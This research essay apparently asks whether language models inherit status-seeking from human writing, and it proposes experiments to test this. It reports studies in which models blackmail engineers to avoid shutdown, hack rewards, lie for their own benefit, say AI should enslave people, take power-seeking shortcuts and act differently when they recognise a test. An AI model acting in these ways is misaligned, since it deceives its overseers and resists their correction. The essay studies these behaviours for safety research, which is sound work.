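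Anthropic is more optimistic about stories. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, including blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, Anthropic now attributes this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and suggests that more training on synthetic stories about ethical AI may be the best remedy. If that explanation is right, the models learned self-preservation from text about AI, and removing that text would not show what effect ordinary human ambition in the remaining text has.

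*Story Imprinting* comes closer to that question because all the characters in its main experiments are human. In one experiment, a helper either advises someone about spreadsheets or comforts someone in distress. The helper gives good advice on both tasks and never states a preference, but the narration hints at one through body language, such as fingers pausing over the keyboard when a colleague mentions a spreadsheet. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, on 4,000 such stories at a time, then asked it to choose between the two kinds of task.

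A model trained on stories in which helpers liked spreadsheets chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 16% after stories in which helpers disliked spreadsheets. The preference also spread to subjects the stories never mentioned. The model trained on stories about liking spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over requests for comforting films or novels 61% of the time, compared with 32% for the model trained on stories about disliking them.

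The Assistant thus made choices that reflected a preference no character had stated. A liking for being in charge might pass from human characters to the Assistant in the same way, but these stories weren't about leadership. The test also recorded only stated choices, and Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred.

In another of the experiments, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helper responding to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and never with polite users. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. So a trait can pass on even when fewer than 2% of the stories show it. But the other stories were about helpful advisers, which may have made it easy for the model to connect the trait with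 the Assistant. When the researchers mixed stories from a related experiment with text like that used in pre-training and trained a base model on the mixture, traits transferred much more weakly.

The Assistant used the verbal quirk of characters from elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a rival quirk from characters at less famous ones. The researchers also mention preliminary evidence that a character's social status affects how much the Assistant adopts from it. This resembles prestige bias in people, but it concerns whom the model copies, and a model could pick up high-status characters' habits without their desire for status.

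In other preliminary tests, stories about AI characters did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people did. If that result holds, the effects Tice and colleagues found may not be limited to writing about machines. *Story Imprinting* also cites work by Grosse and colleagues (2023), who estimated which pre-training documents had most influenced particular answers. For an answer in which the Assistant said it did not want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in the desert. This suggests that human stories can shape what a model says about itself, although nobody retrained the model without the document to check.

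### Insecure code and wishes for control

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without warning the user. The model then became hostile on subjects unrelated to code. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some of the misaligned answers said that AI should enslave people. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces broadly bad behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that training on secure code did not produce it.

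Training a model on insecure code did not make it broadly misaligned when the user in each example had asked for such code, for instance to teach a class about security. The assistant wrote the same kind of code as in the examples where the user had not asked for it, but only in those was it deceiving someone. The persona selection model attributes the difference to what each example implies about the assistant's character. Developers can apply this in a remedy called inoculation prompting, which rewrites training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behaviour.

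The experiment shows that a wish for control can appear in a model without any training text that recommends it. But this wish came with general malice, and the experiment did not separate the two. The hostile answers sound more like a film villain than an employee who wants a promotion. Also, the Assistant itself gave the answers in Betley's examples, whereas most human writing about rank describes other people.

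Changing how training documents present a behaviour has had mixed results. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on tasks (reward hacking). According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), training in the style of pre-training documents removed the broader misalignment by breaking the association between cheating and bad character. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried a similar approach on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens). The documents presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests, but they did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI also failed to prevent it.

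So a model may read many times that a behaviour is harmless or shameful, and this may still not control what it learns when training rewards the behaviour. The same could be true of sermons and children's stories that condemn ambition. A prompt that changes the meaning of each example seems more reliable than a general lesson elsewhere in the training text.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests how the amount of a behaviour in pre-training affects its spread, using small artificial tasks instead of language. Each task has two variants. The researchers set the share of the second variant in pre-training at between 32.5% and 100%, then trained the models on the first variant to represent alignment. They then measured how far misalignment on one task spread to others. For an easy task, the pre-training mixture made little difference. For a hard one, the spread to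 other tasks, relative to the change on the task itself, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the second variant became more common in pre-training. A habit that is common in pre-training may therefore spread more widely if it returns on one task, at least for some tasks. The researchers consider the same experiment in natural language too expensive to run at the scale needed for reliable statistics.

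### Training on a narcissist's answers

No published experiment appears to have varied only the amount of text about ordinary human ambition, rivalry or rank in a model's training data. The closest is *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models on answers to psychological questionnaires. One was the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, whose 40 items include several about enjoying authority and attention. The training examples gave the most narcissistic answer to each item, always either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". A comparison model was trained on the same items with the opposite answers, so both sets of training data covered the same subjects.

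Lulla and colleagues did this with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and also trained versions for Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They then gave the models a different questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores after training on narcissistic answers.

| Trait measured | Original models | After narcissism training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 2.65 | 3.69 | 1.04 |
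| Machiavellianism | 2.73 | 3.81 | 1.08 |
| Psychopathy | 2.16 | 3.36 | 1.20 |

Training on just forty short answers changed the models considerably, but narcissism rose the least of the three traits. The training seems to have made the models generally unpleasant rather than specifically hungry for admiration. They also told a self-serving lie in 54% of test scenarios, up from 34%, and approved more often of harmful actions in moral dilemmas. Training on the opposite answers lowered the overall score, which shows that training on text about narcissism was not enough by itself to raise it.

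Lulla and colleagues infer that pre-training on human writing already put such characters in the models, and that a small push can activate them. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it by varying the pre-training. They also left out the tests in which players compete for resources over many rounds, so a model never had to choose between gaining rank and completing its work. A model that strongly agrees with statements about authority may only have learned how a narcissist would answer a questionnaire.

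### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Training on text can also give a model a trait that the text doesn't describe. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, published in Nature in 2026, one copy of a model acts as a teacher. The researchers tell it that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats. They call this subliminal learning, and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that violent and antisocial traits can pass between models in the same way.

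This could matter for status-seeking because developers often train new models on text written by older ones. A status-seeking older model might pass on that tendency through data that never mentions status, and a filter that searched for suspicious words would miss it.

Recent work makes the effect look more fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied how it depends on LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original table of numbers *W*₀ alone and adds a small correction to it:

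*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Training adjusts two narrow tables, *A* and *B*, whose shared narrow dimension is *r*. α sets the strength of the correction. A *W*₀ with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers. With *r* = 8, *A* and *B* together hold 64,000, or 0.4% as many.

Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 lists from each teacher. The effect was strongest at intermediate values of *r* and disappeared when they adjusted all the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. With *r* = 32, one student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the original 9%. Pre-training adjusts every parameter and covers text in every kind of setting, so this mechanism probably plays little part in pre-training. This conclusion is less certain for OpenAI's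 models, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, produced a similar effect without a teacher. They generated truly random numbers, calculated which ones would push a model towards naming a particular animal, and left some of the others out of training. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between runs that used the same recipe with different random starting points, so the numbers have no shared meaning that a human author could have put there. Subliminal learning may help spread a motive from one model to the next, but it does not explain how the motive would get from human writing into the first model.

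### Models that have read only old or selected books

Several research groups have trained models on writing from a limited period or culture. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text written before 1913. Its post-training also used only vocabulary from historical documents. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese whose knowledge ends in 1840.

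These models' training text contains almost nothing about AI, so if one of them showed status-seeking, modern stories about rebellious machines could not explain it. The text is full of emperors, officers and social climbers, which makes the models promising for studying whether AI learns ambition from human writing. But their developers have mostly tested them on language and history. Luo and colleagues, for example, used 2,344 historical events to test TypewriterLM's knowledge and check whether it really stopped in 1913.

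In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people interact with either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who interacted with Talkie became less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral. The study did not measure the models' dispositions. Yakura and colleagues also point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in the date its training text ends. Talkie and GPT-5.5 also differ in size and post-training, so even a large difference in how they pursued rank would have several possible causes.

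Asking a modern model to imitate the past costs less than pre-training one on period writing, but it is less reliable. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that fine-tuned models could write period prose that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. It tentatively concludes that simulating past views reliably may require pre-training on period writing. Without that, a modern model told to think like a Victorian clerk could still express today's ideas about ambition.

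A simpler comparison changes the kind of writing instead of its date. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words. One was trained on Wikipedia alone, and the other on Wikipedia and a large collection of books that includes many novels. The second was better at predicting words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles, and at keeping track of people in a text. Novels evidently taught it something about how writers present people. Because BERT only fills in missing words, this comparison can't show whether the model also picked up those people's motives.

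## What a decisive test would look like

At least five explanations could account for a model that resists giving up a title, but they predict different things about where else this behaviour should appear.

| Explanation | Base models | Useless rank | Altered corpora | Agents trained without human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance from text | AI characters seek rank before any post-training | Some models pay for it | Rank-seeking changes with how the text portrays it | No interest in useless rank |
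| Obedience to the prompt | Only when the text assigns a role | Only when the prompt hints that it matters | Little change under the same prompt | None, as there is no prompt |
| Instrumental power-seeking | Little, unless a character has a goal that rank serves | Refused once it costs anything | Little change | Yes, wherever rank brings reward |
| Habits rewarded in post-training | Absent | Continues if the title resembles ones that earned reward | Little change under the same post-training | Yes, if training rewards taking charge |
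| Selection among systems | Absent unless earlier systems supplied the text | Only if seeking it once helped systems spread | Little change within one generation | Yes, if rank-seekers leave more copies |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, post-training might reward a model for taking charge and so strengthen an ambitious character it had learned from novels. Researchers therefore need to estimate how much each source contributes, which they can't do from any single column.

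### Rank without human text

A hierarchy among agents is poor evidence of inheritance, because agents never trained on human text can form one. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024), 300 populations of six agents learned by trial and error to play Chicken, a version of the Hawk–Dove game. A hawk gained 5 against a dove, which lost 2. Two doves got nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each. Agents could see only which opponent they faced, and rank itself earned no reward.

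The populations still settled into pecking orders, 248 different ones in all, and passed them on to new populations. This happened because the game's payoffs made it better to yield to an opponent that always plays hawk and to play hawk against one that always yields.

A small extension of the experiment would show how misleading persistence can be. Suppose the experimenters stopped the training and then deducted a point for every victory. The top agent would keep playing hawk, because it gets no information about the new payoffs and its network is no longer being updated. Its earlier training alone would make it hold on to rank at a loss. A language model that does the same could have learned this behavior in post-training, so a test in which rank is useless needs support from the base-model and altered-corpus columns.

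### A title that buys nothing

Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, in *Status as a Valued Resource*, ran a test of this kind on students. Groups of four received 30 cards each and spent some of them on a draw. The winner of the draw then entered a lottery for $20, with a chance of winning that fell by one thirtieth for every card already spent. In one version, the experimenters announced the winner of the draw and encouraged the others to congratulate them. The applause brought no material benefit, and the students never played together again. Average spending still rose from 16.09 to 17.72 cards, an increase of about two standard errors. The whole increase came from the men, whose average rose from 16.68 to 19.70, while the women's spending hardly changed.

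A version for language models could run as follows.

1. An agent gets an ordinary job with an automatic score out of 100, such as repairing a faulty program.
2. A form offers it the title "lead engineer", which other agents will see beside its name. The form explains that the title is optional, carries no authority or access, and expires when the job ends.
3. Taking the title costs *c* points, and *c* varies from 0 to 20 between runs.
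4. In control runs, the form offers a meaningless label, such as "blue group", at the same cost.

The experimenters then fit a curve to the choices:

*P*(takes the title) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *bc*))

The agent takes the title half the time when doing so means giving up *a*/*b* points, and this number is the title's value to the agent. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the agent takes the title 73% of the time when it gives up no points, and the title's value is 4 points. If "blue group" has a value of 1 point, the title's rank accounts for the other 3. If a model takes the title less than half the time when it gives up no points, the title has no positive value to it.

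The control label matters because models respond to almost anything a prompt presents as important. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) told models to maximise points and then said that the best-scoring option would cause them pain. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, gave up points in at least one version of the game once the stated pain or pleasure was strong enough. A follow-up, *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), introduces the penalty with "However", which suggests that a sensible player would take it into account. A form that introduced the title in that way would test obedience to the prompt.

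A test for instrumental power-seeking should make the title useful in some runs. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides a template. It uses two versions of the same office task that allow the same shortcut, but the shortcut helps in only one. Software checks what the agent did to the system, so the score does not depend on the agent's own account. Across all versions, ten models took such shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the agent had no honest way to complete the task, which suggests that usefulness strongly influenced whether models took the shortcut.

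Requiring the agent to give up computing time or file permissions to keep the title would separate the motives further. An agent that seeks power as a means to other goals should refuse, while one that seeks respect might accept.

Offering models several titles can separate *w*, the weight they place on status, from *R*, the status each title brings. Suppose ordinary models would give up 4 points to be lead engineer, 2 to be first author and 1 to be employee of the month. If training on a changed corpus raises these amounts to 8, 4 and 2, it has probably doubled *w*. If only the amount for first author rises, the model has learned to associate more status with that title.

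The experimenters should also instruct one model to pursue titles and confirm that the test detects this. *SysAdmin* (2026) included such a check. Its models sought power in only 1.82% of tasks, a figure that would mean little if the test could not detect power-seeking. The test readily detected it when the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power.

### Matched corpora

Deleting every document about rank would be a bad way to remove ambition from a corpus. It would also remove most history, law and fiction, and the resulting model might decline the title of lead engineer because it barely understood the role. Even a narrower filter has side effects. Tice and colleagues replaced the AI-related writing they removed with repeats of the remaining text, so their filtered model was trained on 453.5 billion different tokens instead of 500 billion. The repetition could explain some of the difference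 between their models.

Rewriting stories avoids much of this. For example, an editing model could write three versions of the story about Linda and David that all contain the same facts about vice-presidents. In the first, David's ambition wins him the job. In the second, he applies only because his manager asked him to, and he recommends Linda warmly. In the third, he is as ambitious as in the first but loses both the job and the friend.

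Researchers would then pre-train models on five corpora:

- **Unchanged:** ordinary text, plus neutral stories to match the amount of new writing in the others.
- **Removed:** the same, with rank-seeking characters throughout the ordinary text rewritten to have other reasons for what they do.
- **Added:** ordinary text, plus stories in which rank-seekers succeed.
- **Failing:** ordinary text, plus the same stories with bad endings for the rank-seekers.
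- **Placebo:** ordinary text, plus stories that give characters an irrelevant trait, such as a love of gardening.

All the characters in the new stories should be human, since the question is whether human ambition passes to an AI. Every model would also take a quiz on who outranks whom and what earns promotion. If the models' scores differ by more than a point or two, a difference in rank-seeking could be due to a difference in knowledge.

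If models inherit rank-seeking from human text, they should show the most of it after the added stories and the least after the removal. The stories in which schemers fail would help show how inheritance works. If a model copies whatever characters often do, these stories should increase how much it will give up for a title almost as much as stories of successful schemers do. If it learns what kind of person deserves imitation, the bad endings should reduce how much it will give up.

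### Corpora with other standards of rank

Natural corpora are harder to match but contain differences an editor might not think of. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, which could be compared with the English model that Luo and colleagues trained on text from before 1913. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to retrain both on equal amounts of text with the same mix of novels, newspapers and law. Otherwise a difference between newspapers and novels could be mistaken for one between Poland and England. *Wieszcz-XIX* also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of same-sized models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, which suits a comparison between periods.

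Before anyone tests the models, historians should rank a list of titles by how much each society admired them. If a model gives up the most for the titles its own society admired most, it has absorbed that society's *R*. The list should also include an invented honour that doesn't appear in the corpus, to help show whether training has also raised *w*.

Post-training could spoil the comparison, because modern example conversations would teach every model today's idea of a successful career and make the models more alike. Yakura and colleagues require the date boundary to hold in the finished system as well as the base model.

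### From base model to final checkpoint

A base model can't fill in a form reliably, but researchers can measure how probable it finds different endings to a story. Each test item would describe an AI system at work, with no hint about ambition, followed by one ending in which it pursues rank and another of the same length in which it doesn't. The average margin over *n* items is

*M* = (1/*n*) Σ [log *p*(rank-seeking ending) − log *p*(modest ending)]

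If *M* rises by 2, the rank-seeking endings become about seven times as probable relative to the modest ones. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a similar margin for misaligned answers. The same items work before and after post-training, so researchers can follow one open model from its first checkpoint to its last. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) did this for social bias at 40 pre-training checkpoints.

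If *M* for AI characters rises during pre-training and stays high afterwards, text is the likely source. A sudden rise when the model starts earning reward as an agent would suggest that the model learned a habit because it was rewarded. To check, researchers could post-train two copies of the base model, one on tasks that reward taking charge and one on tasks that never do. They could also measure *M* on a matching set of stories about people, to see whether the model has only become better at writing ambitious characters.

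### Turning ambition up and down

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, the patterns of activity that differed between the two readings reflected how the model represented the speaker. Fine-tuning on harmful advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, while removing random patterns of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the patterns to the original model made 5.6% of its answers misaligned at a low strength and 45.4% at a higher one, but even higher strengths mostly produced nonsense.

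For ambition, one description would say that the speaker wants rank and the other that the speaker is indifferent to it. The agent would then take the title test at several doses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives an instruction for creating a power-seeking contrast, which describes someone who wants power because they believe it is "necessary to achieve meaningful objectives". That person wants power as a means, so a description of status-seeking should instead say that the speaker wants the title even when it achieves nothing.

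An ambition pattern might also make the agent more active in general. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports separate attempts to adjust five traits, all of which mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The price of "blue group" is a useful check because it should stay the same if the pattern is specific to rank.

Removing a pattern can also affect more than intended. In Nadaf's experiment, the model no longer gave the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have kept it from learning that advice as well as from generalizing it. Nadaf also took the patterns from a model that had already been post-trained, so they could have come from either pretraining or post-training. A study of inheritance should look for them in base models trained on the different corpora.

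### How many trials and how many models

Suppose models trained on unchanged text take a costly title in 10% of trials, and models trained on the added stories take it in 15%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. These choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the trials needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

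Smaller experiments can detect only larger gaps. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calculated that detecting an effect about as large as the gap between 10% and 21% would take 138 trials per condition.

The formula assumes independent trials, but 680 answers from one model all depend on the same training run. They give a precise average for that model without showing how much the result would vary if another model were trained on the same corpus. Two such models can differ because their training started from different random numbers or used the documents in a different order. In Nadaf's experiments, three fine-tuning runs on the same insecure code produced misaligned answers 5.3%, 4.3% and 2.3% of the time, though some of that spread is sampling error.

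Suppose the true rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With one model per corpus and unlimited trials, the difference between two corpora has a standard error of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. If each model gets 680 trials, the number of models needed per corpus is

*k* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 × 0.03² + 0.2175/680) / 0.05² ≈ 6.7

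Here 0.2175 is the value of the middle bracket in the previous formula. In practice the researchers need about eight runs, because they must also estimate the spread from those few runs.

Eight runs on each of five corpora would take 800,000 hours of H100 time if each of the 40 runs took 20,000 hours, as Tice and colleagues' runs did. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that 25 repeated runs would cost about $10 million and left them out for that reason. Smaller models make repetition affordable. *PolyPythias* (2025) provided ten runs at each of five sizes, which researchers could use now to measure how much *M* varies between runs. Small models can't work as agents, so a realistic plan would measure *M* in many small models and run the title test on a few large ones.

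Questions can be dependent too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether models try to expand their own resources or role, using 30 questions with six paraphrases each. It counts these as 30 independent items, not 180, because a model that grabs resources in one version will probably do so in the others. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends statistical models that separate such sources of variation.

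Kaplan also compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and reports how large a change the test could have missed. If the five corpora produced similar prices, that figure would show whether the experiment had ruled out inheritance or was too small to detect it.

### Questionnaires, roles and recognised tests

Models' answers to questionnaires are a poor guide to what they do, though a questionnaire would be much easier to run than any of these tests. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.09, on average, with people's ratings of their behaviour. Replacing scales built for humans with items written for models therefore doesn't solve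 the problem. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) found that models with less prejudiced scores sometimes behaved with more prejudice, for example when writing reference letters.

*MindShift* (2025) evaluates a clinical personality test more favourably, partly because models' scores moved in the expected direction when prompts described a personality. But this result shows that a model can answer in character, which makes a questionnaire about motives hard to trust.

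Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that specific questions predict models' behaviour better than broad ones. When models stated their intentions and then did a task in the same conversation, their intentions and behaviour correlated at about 0.40 across three tasks, while broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. In separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for some behaviours, including sycophancy. A model asked whether it wants the title may then act to match its answer, so the questionnaire and the title test should be run in separate conversations.

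To compare models with people, researchers must also first show that a scale works the same way for both, according to Lin (2025) in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. A model and a manager could both agree that they enjoy being in charge, but the answer might predict only the manager's behaviour. Measuring how many points participants would give up has the same problem, since a point may matter more to a student than to a model. Comparisons between models with the same post-training are safer.

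Role-play could confound the test even without an assigned persona, because an office full of job titles can lead the model to act like an office worker. Researchers should repeat the test with several different system prompts and in settings where people rarely compete, such as sorting weather records. A tendency that appears only in offices is probably role-play. If the model gives up roughly as much for status in every setting, the tendency is closer to a motive, although a character that the model plays everywhere would be hard to distinguish from one.

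Models may also recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined. Recognising a test does not always change behaviour, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting results. If post-training has taught models to look modest when tested, they may give up less for the title in a test than they would elsewhere. Researchers can place the offer inside long, ordinary jobs and ask people to rate how much each version looks like a test. If models give up less for the title in versions that look more like tests, the versions that look least like tests give the best estimate.

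Written reasoning can also hide a tendency. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even if three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Researchers should therefore run the title test with reasoning on and off, since an agent that declines the title after reasoning might take it when its operator turns reasoning off to save money.
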